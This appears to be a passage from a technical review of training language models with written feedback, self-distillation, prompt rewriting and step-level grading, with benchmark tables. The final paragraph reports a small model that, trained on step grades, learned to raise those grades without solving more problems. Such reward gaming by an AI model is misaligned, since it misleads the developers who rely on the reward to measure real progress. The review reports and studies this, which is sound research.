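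In one of their examples, the student's prompt asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The self-teacher's prompt adds a reference solution, which finds the derivative 6x + 2 and gets 14. It then asks for a solution "using your own approach", so that the self-teacher doesn't just favour the reference's wording. As in SDPO, the self-teacher generates no text, and the software computes probabilities for the student's attempt under both prompts.

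OPSD uses forward KL, KL(teacher‖student), where the teacher is the self-teacher, while SDPO uses reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher). According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), forward KL usually pushes the student to cover all the options to which the teacher gives high probability, while reverse KL usually pushes it to concentrate on one of them.

The order also determines how strongly training can promote a token that the student rarely chooses. A model gives each token a raw score, which the software then converts into a probability. Under forward KL, the push on a token's score is the teacher's probability minus the student's. Suppose the student gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.001 and the self-teacher gives it 0.95. Forward KL pushes the score up by 0.949. Reverse KL scales its push by the student's own probability, so the push is only about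 0.01. If the student makes the same mistake almost every time, pure reverse KL may therefore correct it very slowly, even when the feedback is clear.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a few purely stylistic tokens produced much larger divergences in the loss than the tokens that expressed the mathematics. A self-teacher that has just been given a tidy solution assigns higher probabilities to tidy phrases, whether or not they matter. The researchers therefore capped how much any single vocabulary entry can add to the loss at each position.

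OPSD generates less text than GRPO but doesn't necessarily use less computing. It makes one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while the GRPO runs it was compared with made eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. Robert and Qader cite a measurement with equal budgets in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2, because OPSD computes the probabilities twice. They say the advantage of OPSD is that it needs fewer steps. They also warn that such a detailed signal can narrow the range of solutions a model produces.

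### Turning phrases into rewards

SDPO relies on the model to connect the feedback with the right tokens. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes that connection explicit by having a separate model mark the phrases that the critique concerns, then converting the marks into numbers.

They first have OpenAI's GPT-4o write critiques of sample answers and list the good and poor phrases in each. The critique has to support every phrase on the lists. A smaller model with 8 billion weights then learns to produce critiques and lists of the same kind. During training, this smaller model reads each new answer, and the software gives every token a reward δₜ:

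- +1 if the token is in a good phrase
- −1 if it is in a poor phrase
- 0 otherwise

The basic update is Σₜ δₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, hₜ), so each token's reward determines whether training makes that token more or less likely. Wang and colleagues use these rewards in PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that trains a value model. PPO adds a discounted share of later rewards to each token's advantage, so a penalty for a poor phrase also lowers the advantages of the words that led to it.

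In one example, a critique faults a summary of a writer's post for leaving out the worry that a publisher may reject the manuscript. GPT-4o marks "200 page unpublished novel" as good, and "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. The omission has no tokens to mark, so training makes the two phrases marked as poor less likely, although they may be harmless, and gives the model no signal to mention the worry.

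The conversion also discards any fix the critique suggests. In the `range` example, `+ 1` would get −1, but the words "use n" would have no effect on the closing bracket. Song and colleagues object that turning text into rewards for phrases reduces it to the same kind of number that ordinary reinforcement learning uses. Those numbers are still assigned more precisely if the marking is accurate. On summaries, the smaller model found only 43% of the tokens labelled as poor, and 58% of the tokens it marked as poor had that label. On programs, the figures were 71% and 84%.

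### Bias and variance in SDPO

GRPO calculates its advantages from the reward, so chance errors cancel out over many groups and the average update points towards higher expected reward. SDPO's loss doesn't include the reward, and its advantages depend on how the self-teacher interprets the feedback, which makes them biased.

An error message might name line 8 when the mistake is in line 2. If the self-teacher responds by changing line 8, it will probably also change the wrong line in other attempts with similar messages. Averaging over a thousand attempts would then reduce random variation in the update but would not correct this error.

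SDPO has lower variance in exchange. GRPO needs many attempts before its rewards and penalties for harmless tokens cancel out, while SDPO gives those tokens an advantage close to 0 in each attempt. Hübotter and colleagues compare this to a familiar choice in reinforcement learning between measuring the reward of complete attempts, which is unbiased but noisy, and using a learned estimate, which is steadier but may be wrong.

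A simple way to combine the two signals is a weighted average:

A = λ × A(GRPO) + (1 − λ) × A(SDPO)

The table shows this for a failed attempt at the `range` problem, using the probabilities above and a group in which two of eight attempts succeeded. The blend uses λ = 0.9, the value Hübotter and colleagues chose.

| Token | GRPO | Text2Grad's reward | SDPO | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `def` | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.23 |
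| `+ 1` | −0.25 | −1 | −2.89 | −0.51 |
| Closing bracket, not chosen | None | None | +2.25 | +0.23 |

The blend still penalises harmless tokens such as `def`, but it penalises the mistake, `+ 1`, more than twice as heavily. SDPO supplies more than half of the penalty on `+ 1`, even though λ = 0.9 gives it little weight, because its advantages can be much larger than GRPO's.

Whether blending helps depends on how well the model can interpret feedback. The blend did much better than SDPO alone with Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, but slightly worse with Qwen3-8B. Hübotter and colleagues argue that a weak model is an unreliable self-teacher, so the reward keeps training on course, but that this cruder signal can hinder a stronger model.

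### When a better teacher makes the student worse

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* proves that a self-distillation training step with reverse KL can lower the student's expected reward, even when the self-teacher gives better answers than the student.

The paper's example has three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The table shows how a small step changes the student's probabilities, in percentage points, under two losses. The step is a natural gradient step of size 0.1, an idealised update that adjusts the probabilities directly.

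| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change with reverse KL | Change with forward cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | +1.28 | +2.5 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | −6.43 | −4.0 |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | +5.15 | +1.5 |
| Expected reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.019 | +0.005 |

The teacher gives the mediocre answer only a ninth of the probability that the student gives it, so a reverse-KL step sharply lowers the student's probability for that answer. The lost probability goes to the other two answers, mostly to the bad one because the student already gives it a high probability, so the expected reward falls. In general, a reverse-KL step raises the expected reward only if the answers that the student produces more often than the teacher does tend to have lower rewards.

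The harm in this example would be temporary if the teacher never changed. Reverse KL reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher, so enough steps would bring the expected reward up to 0.325. In SDPO, however, the self-teacher changes along with the student, so a fall in the student's reward could make the next self-teacher worse.

The proposed remedy, DistIL, adapts an older imitation learning algorithm called DAgger. In DAgger, the learner acts and an expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches. At each position in the student's attempt, DistIL minimises forward cross-entropy, −Σ π(teacher) × log π(student). A small step then moves the student's probabilities straight towards the teacher's. The expected reward rises by the step size times the teacher's lead over the student, which is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 in the table. The loss needs only samples from the teacher,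 so the teacher could be a human expert or a model with hidden probabilities.

This guarantee holds only if the teacher is better on average, the steps are small, and the student can represent the change. The proof also does not account for a changed student reaching different points in its later attempts.

Forward cross-entropy differs from forward KL only by a term that depends on the teacher, so both losses push the student in the same direction at any one position. Ignoring OPSD's limit on individual tokens, the objection therefore applies to SDPO's reverse KL but not to OPSD's forward KL.

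The same paper also criticises how these methods assign credit. SDPO and OPSD compare the student and the self-teacher at each position and take the preceding text as given. If an early choice leads to a passage where the two disagree strongly, these methods correct the later tokens without attributing any of that disagreement to the early choice. DistIL adds a term that carries later disagreement back to earlier tokens.

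The paper proves that the extra term can matter by constructing a two-step problem in which a student first chooses among options a, b and c. The student and teacher agree on the first choice but disagree after option a, where the student can't fully match the teacher. The reward is 1 for choosing b first. Without the extra term, the student keeps choosing each option a third of the time. Adding the term makes the student choose a less often and raises its expected reward from 1/3 to 2/5.

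The example's result depends on which option is rewarded. If the reward had been for option a, the same term would have lowered the expected reward from 1/3 to 1/5. Disagreement with the teacher signals a bad choice only if the teacher is right about what follows. The experimental results are also mixed. Removing the term made DistIL less accurate on materials science questions, but Hübotter and colleagues tried a similar term in SDPO and measured no gain.

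### A hint at one faulty turn

In May 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released Composer 2.5, a commercial coding model trained with self-distillation from feedback. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* presents the method as a fix for poor credit assignment in attempts that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

In Cursor's example, the model tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, gets the message "Tool not found", and then makes many valid calls. One error among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final result. If the attempt succeeds, GRPO would even make the faulty call more likely, along with everything else the model did in that attempt.

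Cursor's developers deal with the faulty turn separately. They insert a short hint into the text at the point where the model tried to call an unavailable tool. The hint begins "Reminder: Available tools…" and lists the tools. With the hint in its prompt, the model gives the unavailable tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one. The model with the hint serves as the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. A KL loss moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only.

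The hint does not correct the rest of the attempt, so the self-teacher has little opportunity to change parts that were already fine. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole attempt, which keeps training tied to whether the task succeeded. This resembles Hübotter and colleagues' blend, except that the developers choose where the feedback applies.

A person or program still has to find the faulty turn and write a suitable hint. This is easy when a tool is missing, because the error message marks the place and the software already has the list of tools. Cursor also used hints to improve coding style and how the model communicates with users, where no error message marks the problem. Its announcement doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without the hints.

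## Do AI systems learn from fewer attempts when told why they failed?

Several research groups have run the comparison missing from Cursor's announcement. They trained one copy of a model with rich feedback and another with rewards alone, then compared the scores. The copy trained with rich feedback usually scores higher, by anywhere from less than one percentage point to about 85, depending on the task, the model and the source of the feedback.

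A method can need fewer attempts than GRPO and still take longer, because computing time also includes running tests, writing critiques and recomputing probabilities. The number of training steps doesn't show how many attempts a method used, since one step, which is a single update of the weights, can use one attempt or thousands.

### Programming problems with error messages

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 contest problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, all dated February to May 2025. The GRPO run learned only from whether each program passed its tests, while SDPO's self-teacher also had access to failed tests and crash reports. Before this training, the model solved 27.9% of the problems. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. Its lead was largest on the medium and hard problems.

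These scores measure how well the model learned those 131 problems, not how well it solves new ones. Training used a random half of each problem's tests, and the final score used all of them. The comparison between the two methods is fair because both trained on the same material. Hübotter and colleagues also cite Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but that comparison is less fair because Claude Sonnet 4 presumably had no such training.

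The same researchers also tried SDPO on tasks that return no messages: university-level science questions and choosing the right call to a software tool. If one attempt in a group succeeded, the self-teacher received it as input when re-scoring the failures. The researchers compared SDPO with GRPO by training two models on five tasks, tuning the settings of both methods and giving each five hours on the same hardware. SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%.

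SDPO scored higher than GRPO in seven of the ten comparisons. The largest difference was in chemistry with the model Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where SDPO reached 80.0% and the better of two GRPO versions reached 57.5%. SDPO matched GRPO's five-hour score in 50 minutes. GRPO scored about three points higher in biology with both models, and in tool use with Olmo3. No run included a written explanation, so SDPO's advantage doesn't always depend on one.

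### Before the first success

On a problem that the model almost never solves, GRPO can't start learning until an attempt succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues looked for such problems in LiveCodeBench and chose those that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. That corresponds to a success rate below about 1 in 2,100 for a single attempt. They dropped the problems that no method solved, which left nine, and compared three ways of spending up to 2,750 attempts on each one:

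- **Independent attempts.** The model starts afresh each time, as it would under GRPO until the first success.
- **A long conversation.** The prompt contains the feedback on earlier attempts, and the software deletes the oldest feedback when the prompt is full.
- **SDPO.** The model updates its weights after every 16 attempts, using the feedback on them.

SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for the conversation. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative to reach a 22% chance of success. On 19 somewhat easier problems, the success rates were closer, at 78% for SDPO, 72.3% for independent attempts and 68.4% for the conversation. SDPO also solved one problem that neither alternative solved, first succeeding on attempt 321, after 20 updates.

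At the start, the self-teacher also had zero accuracy on 78% of these problems, even with one round of feedback in its prompt. The model could therefore learn from feedback that didn't reveal a solution. Each update made it slightly less likely to repeat its latest mistakes, until an attempt worked.

Nine problems is a small sample, and leaving out the unsolved ones makes all three success rates look higher than they would be on hard problems in general. The result still supports the theoretical argument about rewards that are always 0, since the model could learn from error messages when it could not learn from the reward.

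### Critiques from a larger model

In those experiments, all the feedback came from test runs and the model's own successes. Song and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the help of written critiques from a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights. The table gives Llama's scores on its first attempt, without a critique. RLTF-SD trains the model on revised answers, and RLTF-FM trains it to predict the critique.

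| Test | Untrained | GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, first training set | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, second training set | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench, stories scored from 1 to 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, scored from 1 to 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

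In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the solver works out from characters' statements which of them always tell the truth and which always lie. Critiques more than doubled GRPO's score on these puzzles but added only 2 to 8 points on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Song and colleagues explain that critiques speed up learning most when the test closely resembles the training problems, as it does with puzzles. Another reason, their examples suggest, is that reinforcement learning can get stuck in a bad habit, such as declaring every problem impossible, which a critique can point out directly.

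On another puzzle, Binary Matrix, the simpler use of feedback produced most of the gain. Ordinary GRPO reached 12.5% accuracy. When the model could also read a critique and make a second attempt, and GRPO rewarded both attempts, its first attempts were right 95.0% of the time. RLTF-SD and RLTF-FM added only about three points.

The critic had about 29 times as many weights as the learner. If it could solve a puzzle itself, it could put much of the solution into its critique, and the learner would then learn from the larger model's knowledge, much as in distillation. This may explain some of the gain over GRPO. The main comparison can't show how much, because it doesn't include a learner trained directly on the critic's solutions or one with a critic of its own size.

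Text2Grad, which converts critiques into rewards for individual phrases, raises the same question, because its reward model learned from critiques written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues compared it with PPO, which received a single score for each answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 61.1% on four programming tests before training, 62.5% after PPO and 66.1% after Text2Grad. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, Text2Grad scored 34.7% and PPO 32.4%.

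Text2Grad also converged 22% faster than PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. Its summaries overlapped more with human ones, scoring 0.291 against PPO's 0.262 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Scheurer and colleagues' older method, which fine-tunes the model on revised answers, did about as well as PPO on both summaries and programs. Whether written feedback worked better than a single score therefore depended largely on how training used it.

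### Advice on open-ended tasks

For tasks such as giving recommendations or writing stories, developers often have another model judge each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. *LLM-as-a-Coach*, which researchers at Microsoft published in July 2026, compares two ways of using that model. In the GRPO version, the model gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. In the coaching version, it uses the same rubric to write general advice, such as "Use varied and specific descriptors rather than repeating general superlatives." A teacher with this advice in its prompt then re-scores the student's answer, much as in SDPO.

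Both versions trained on 7,500 real user requests, with eight attempts per request. The feedback model was either a frozen copy of the learner or GPT-4o. Each cell in the table gives the result with scores, then the result with advice.

| Learner and feedback model | Unseen requests | AlpacaEval | WildBench | ArenaHard | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, itself | 79.2 → 80.0 | 37.3 → 40.0 | 18.4 → 21.8 | 30.5 → 31.0 | 74.3 → 76.0 |
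| Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o | 80.4 → 80.7 | 38.2 → 37.4 | 19.2 → 22.0 | 31.2 → 31.9 | 74.4 → 75.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B, itself | 76.0 → 77.1 | 45.9 → 50.8 | 42.1 → 47.5 | 23.3 → 26.2 | 78.8 → 78.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GPT-4o | 76.8 → 78.2 | 44.7 → 48.5 | 40.3 → 46.2 | 22.5 → 25.1 | 77.8 → 78.0 |

Advice did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Its lead was small on unseen requests of the kind used in training, at most 1.4 points, and larger on AlpacaEval and WildBench. It lost once, on AlpacaEval with Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o. Both methods used the same number of attempts, so the experiment shows that advice led to a higher final score, but not how many fewer attempts it might need to match the other method.

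The results with a copy of the learner as coach are the most informative. That coach knew no more than the learner, so the gain did not require a more capable coach. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, but both versions used them. Replacing the copy with GPT-4o as coach improved the advice-trained models on unseen requests but made them worse in six of the eight comparisons on other benchmarks.

GPT-4o also scored all the answers, so the results partly reflect its preferences. Each score is the average of a run's three best checkpoints (saved versions of the model), which makes every method look slightly better than it would perform in practice. The researchers checked their main conclusions with a stronger judge and found the same trends.

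A later paper, *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026), trains the coach itself on mathematics problems. The trained coach's advice then improved a model's performance on harder mathematics problems, a simple game and tests of following instructions. The model had the advice in its prompt during these tests, so the results show better coaching but don't show that a student learns faster.

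### Rewriting a prompt, program or molecule

Feedback can also improve a system without changing its weights. Many companies use models they can't retrain, but they can rewrite the prompt. The same approach works for anything a model can write as text and a program or judge can evaluate, including code and molecules.

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, use a simple cycle:

1. A language model reads the best version so far and all the feedback collected on earlier versions, then writes a new version.
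2. An evaluator compares the new version with the best one, chooses between them and explains its choice.
3. If the evaluator prefers the new version, it becomes the best version.
4. The software saves the explanation in either case, and the cycle begins again.

In one test, the model wrote code to draw a unicorn, and the feedback included remarks such as "make sure the legs are connected to the body". A right-or-wrong verdict would not have indicated what to change.

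Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, improve the prompts of systems that call a language model several times, for example to search for a document, summarise it and search again. GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, each a complete set of prompts for the system:

1. The software chooses a candidate and runs it on a small batch of training problems.
2. It records what the system wrote at each stage, along with the score and any messages from the evaluator.
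3. A language model reads this record, looks for the cause of the failures and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. The software runs the new candidate on the same batch. If the score improves, it tests the candidate on a separate set of problems and adds it to the pool.

GEPA chooses which candidate to continue from among those with the top score on at least one problem in the separate set, favouring those that lead on many. It drops any candidate that another one matches or beats on every problem. Because it doesn't always choose the candidate with the best average, a prompt that handles an unusual case can be kept long enough for later prompts to include its lesson.

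In one example, the system has to search twice to answer a question. The original prompt for the second search was a single line asking for a query. GEPA's version is about a page long and includes a lesson from past failures: if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the second query should name the region. That one sentence changed how the system handles every similar question. GRPO would have needed many successes and failures to make the same change through the weights.

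Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks using Qwen3-8B. GRPO made 24,000 attempts per task and GEPA used up to 35 times fewer, yet GEPA scored 6 points higher on average and up to 20 points higher on a single task. Lee and colleagues reused four of these tasks and the published GRPO and GEPA scores:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Feedback Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
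| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 38.8 |
| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 60.0 |
| PUPA, using an outside model without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 90.9 |

GRPO learned almost nothing on HotpotQA and got slightly worse on IFBench, so it was a weak baseline on those two tasks. Its 24,000 attempts were less than half a percent of the 5.3 million used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The comparison shows that rewriting prompts makes better use of a small number of attempts, but not which method would do better with a large number. GEPA leads by an average of about 10 points on these four tasks and 6 points on all six, which implies that GRPO did slightly better on average on the other two, both sets of mathematics problems.

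Lee and colleagues also used Feedback Descent to design molecules to bind to six medically relevant proteins. The score rewards strong binding, as estimated by a simulation, and subtracts up to 10 points from molecules that don't resemble drugs. After 1,000 cycles, the best molecules averaged 9.91, compared with 8.90 for REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method. For three of the proteins, Feedback Descent beat the best of about 260,000 molecules in a reference database. When the model was told only whether each new molecule was better than the last, the average was 8.17, hardly more than the 8.13 with no feedback.

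However, REINVENT had less information than Feedback Descent. Feedback Descent's feedback included chemical measurements and similar compounds from databases, and its prompt described the target protein. Its language model had also learned some chemistry in earlier training. Its lead over REINVENT reflects all of this information, not just explanations of what was wrong with each molecule.

Feedback Descent, which rewrites text, did much worse when Song and colleagues tested it against their own methods. On Knights and Knaves it scored 5.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 5.8% and far below the 80% and 88% that their weight training reached. On MATH500 it scored about 42%, while GRPO scored at least 53%. But on the stories in LitBench it scored 8.25 out of 10, well above GRPO's 6.83 and close to RLTF-FM's 8.40.

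A likely explanation is that a prompt can specify what readers want but can't make a model reliable at long chains of deduction. A few sentences of feedback can replace thousands of attempts when the model already has the ability and only lacks the right instructions, as with the second search query, but training has to change the weights if the model lacks the ability.

### The cost of a training step

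Li, Hong and Lan (2026), in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, made the timing measurement that Robert and Qader cite. They trained Qwen3-8B on eight H100 processors, with eight attempts per problem for both methods. In OPSD, the self-teacher receives either a reference solution or only the correct answer.

| Seconds per step | GRPO | OPSD |
|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Checking answers | 1.1 | 1.1 |
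| Updating the weights | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Total | 11.2 | 20.6 |

At these speeds, 1,500 steps take 4.7 hours with GRPO and 8.6 hours with OPSD. After 1,500 steps, the model trained with OPSD solved 24.4% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, and the one trained with GRPO solved 21.6%. GRPO could have completed about 2,760 steps in 8.6 hours, but Li and colleagues don't report a score for it after that many steps. They calculate a gain per second by dividing OPSD's final lead by the time one step takes, which doesn't show which method is ahead after equal time.

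The ratio of 20.6 to 11.2 seconds depends on how self-distillation is set up and on the software. In its original form, OPSD makes one short attempt per problem, so it would spend much less time generating text. The updates took five times as long, although computing the probabilities a second time, as OPSD must, should add only about a third to the arithmetic. This is probably partly because Li and colleagues compared the student and self-teacher on the entire vocabulary at every position. Hübotter and colleagues compared them on about 100 tokens and measured only a small increase in time per step.

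Training time also depends on the length of the attempts, because generating text is usually the slowest part of a step. On the science and tool tasks, models trained with SDPO wrote answers less than a third as long as those from models trained with GRPO. The five-hour comparisons include both the time saved by shorter answers and the time added by the self-teacher, so they are better evidence about computing time than a count of steps or attempts.

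The measure that matters most depends on whether attempts or updates take more time and compute. If each attempt involves hours of work by an agent or a compute-heavy simulation, saving attempts is worth a slower update. Attempts at short mathematics problems with an automatic checker take little compute, and a method that needs half as many steps but twice the compute per step uses the same total.

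### Where the lead shrinks

SDPO depends on the model's ability to understand feedback about its own mistakes, and small models are worse at this. Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. SDPO clearly beat GRPO on the larger models but only slightly on the smaller ones. With an older family of models, SDPO beat GRPO at 7 billion weights but did worse at 1.5 billion.

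SDPO's lead over GRPO doesn't necessarily keep growing with model size. Li and colleagues trained models with 8 and 32 billion weights on about 113,000 mathematics and programming problems and tested them on new ones. Across five tests, SDPO beat GRPO by 1.5 to 3.4 points with the smaller model and by 1.1 to 3.6 points with the larger one. On new programming problems, the smaller model scored 34.5% with SDPO and 32.0% with GRPO. That 2.5-point gap is much narrower than the 7.6 points Hübotter and colleagues found on the 131 problems they used for both training and testing.

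SDPO's lead shrinks further, to about one point, against DAPO, an improved variant of GRPO that also learns from rewards alone. DAPO scored 33.4% on the same programming problems. Improving the binary-reward method can therefore produce some of the gain over plain GRPO that would otherwise be credited to rich feedback.

Feedback that contains little information also limits what a self-teacher can add. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it contains at most about 10 bits. Li and colleagues divide this over an attempt of about 500 tokens, which gives at most about 0.02 bits per token. They also measured how much the extra information changed the self-teacher's log-probability for each token the student had written. The average change was 0.90 for one set of problems with full worked solutions, but only 0.039 for AIME problems with just the final answer.

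Hindsight Self-Distillation addresses this by showing the self-teacher a successful attempt from the same group. The signal is then strongest where the failed attempt first departs from the successful one. With this method, the smaller model scored 28.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 24.4% with OPSD, although each step took 24.1 seconds. If no attempt in the group succeeds, the self-teacher again has only the final answer, so the method helps least on the hardest problems.

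Differences of a few points on such tests are weak evidence. Robert and Qader note that each AIME has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth more than three points, and changing the random seed can shift a score by as much as 15 points. Averaging over many attempts, as Li and colleagues do, reduces this noise, but the test still has only 30 problems. Some Qwen models also improve when the reward is random, an effect that other researchers did not find with Llama or OLMo. Llama's large gains on logic puzzles and Olmo3's on chemistry questions are therefore stronger evidence than a three-point lead for Qwen on a mathematics competition.

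## Is it enough to grade each step or criterion?

Feedback can show where an answer failed without a written explanation. In process supervision, a person or a model grades each step of an attempt. With a rubric, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Both methods produce several grades per attempt.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate step grading with a school algebra problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a model generates this solution, with a mistake in step 3:

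1. Call the numerator x. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
2. The fraction equals 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7).
3. Multiply out the bracket: 5x = 6x − 7.
4. Subtract 5x from both sides and add 7: x = 7.
5. The numerator is 7.

| Signal | Result for this solution |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 0 |
| Step grades | 1, 1, 0, then no grade |
| Rubric | Correct equation: yes (weight 4). Correct algebra: no (weight 3). Correct answer: no (weight 3). Total: 0.4 |
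| Critique | "Multiply both terms in the bracket by 2. The last term should be −14." |

Training on the final answer alone treats all five steps as equally bad, including the two correct ones. Step grades separate the correct steps from the mistake. The rubric shows that the equation was right and the algebra was wrong, but training usually uses only the total score.

Step 4 is awkward to grade because it follows correctly from a false equation. Lightman and colleagues stop grading at the first error, so their step grades contain the same information as a final grade when the solution is correct, and add only the position of the first mistake when it is wrong.

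### Early experiments, 2022 and 2023

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. They trained one version of a model with 70 billion weights by reinforcement learning from final answers. They trained another to imitate solutions written by people, which they counted as process supervision because the solutions show every step. Each version made 96 attempts per problem and gave the most common answer. The first version was wrong on 23.5% of problems and the second on 22.3%.

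The two approaches differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions that reached the right answer, reviewers found wrong steps in 12.4% of those from the best model trained directly on final answers without human-written solutions, and in 3.8% of those from a model that imitated human-written solutions and then learned from step grades. These figures are rough, since they come from 200 solutions per model and the reviewers often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both reviewers saw gives 2.1% and 0.5%, and counting those that at least one saw gives 22.8% and 7.1%.

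The step grades may not explain this difference at all. A third model imitated the same human solutions and then learned from final answers alone. Among its solutions that reached the correct answer, 3.7% contained wrong steps. Starting from good examples seems to have mattered more than the kind of grade used afterward.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and far more grades. People graded about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model based on GPT-4 learned to predict their grades. A solution's score was the product of the predicted probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from newer exams, choosing among 100 solutions gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on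 final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller, controlled test. They used their large reward model in place of human graders and had it grade the same solutions in both ways. Small reward models trained on the step grades chose better solutions than those trained on the other grades, at every amount of data. However, Lightman and colleagues never used these reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they showed that step grades help a system choose among finished answers, but not whether they help it learn to write better ones.

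### Producing step grades automatically

Human grades are expensive, so developers often estimate them from final answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team did this. A model completes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step's grade is the share of completions that reach the known answer. A cruder version marks the step as correct if at least one completion reaches that answer.

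This measures the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is correct. After the false equation in step 3, the model might notice the mistake in two of eight completions and still reach 14. The step would then get a grade of 0.25, or count as correct under the cruder rule. A correct step can also get a low grade if the model often makes mistakes later.

The Qwen team trained reward models on grades from three sources and tested how well they found the first mistake in a solution. The error-finding score below combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions. The last column shows how often each reward model picked a correct answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven tests.

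| Source of step grades | Training samples | Error-finding score | Right answer picked from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight completions per step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The reward model trained on human grades was the best at finding errors and used the least data, but even it located the mistake in only 30% of faulty solutions to the hardest problems. The order of the three models reverses in the last column, where all three scored below a majority vote, which got 66.2%. A reward model can therefore be good at picking answers without being good at checking steps. Zhang and colleagues improved the automatic grades by keeping only solutions where the completions and the judge agreed on where the mistake was. That left about 40% of the data, and the resulting reward model found errors about as well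 as one trained on all of the judge's grades.

Other methods don't need a grade for each step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from right-or-wrong labels and updates its reward model as the learner changes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge to write out its reasoning about a solution and then predict whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the prediction. This should make the judge better at checking steps if it can't predict correctly without checking them, but it does little to teach the judge to catch mistakes that leave the answer unchanged.

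Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that even a perfect estimate of the chance of success can be the wrong thing to reward. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two opening steps. The first leads to a right answer 90% of the time, whatever comes next. The second currently leads to a right answer 40% of the time, but would do so every time if the model followed it with the best next step. If the reward is the sum of the chances of success after the opening step and the next one, the first route earns 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the second earns at most 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. Training would therefore favour the first route, even though the second can succeed every time.

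Rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of success fixes this. The chance before the first step is 0.65, so the first route gets 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 and the second gets −0.25 + 0.6 = 0.35. The mistake in the fraction problem would also get a negative reward, because it lowers the chance of success, even if that chance stays above zero.

### Training on step grades

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) tested step grades in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The most direct method multiplies an attempt's step grades together and uses the product as the attempt's reward in GRPO. With a learner of 1.5 billion weights, this method scored only 14.2% on MATH-500, while GRPO with a binary reward scored 39.8%. The learner had found ways to raise its step grades without solving more problems. With 7 billion weights, the two methods were nearly equal, at 61.0% and 61.7%.

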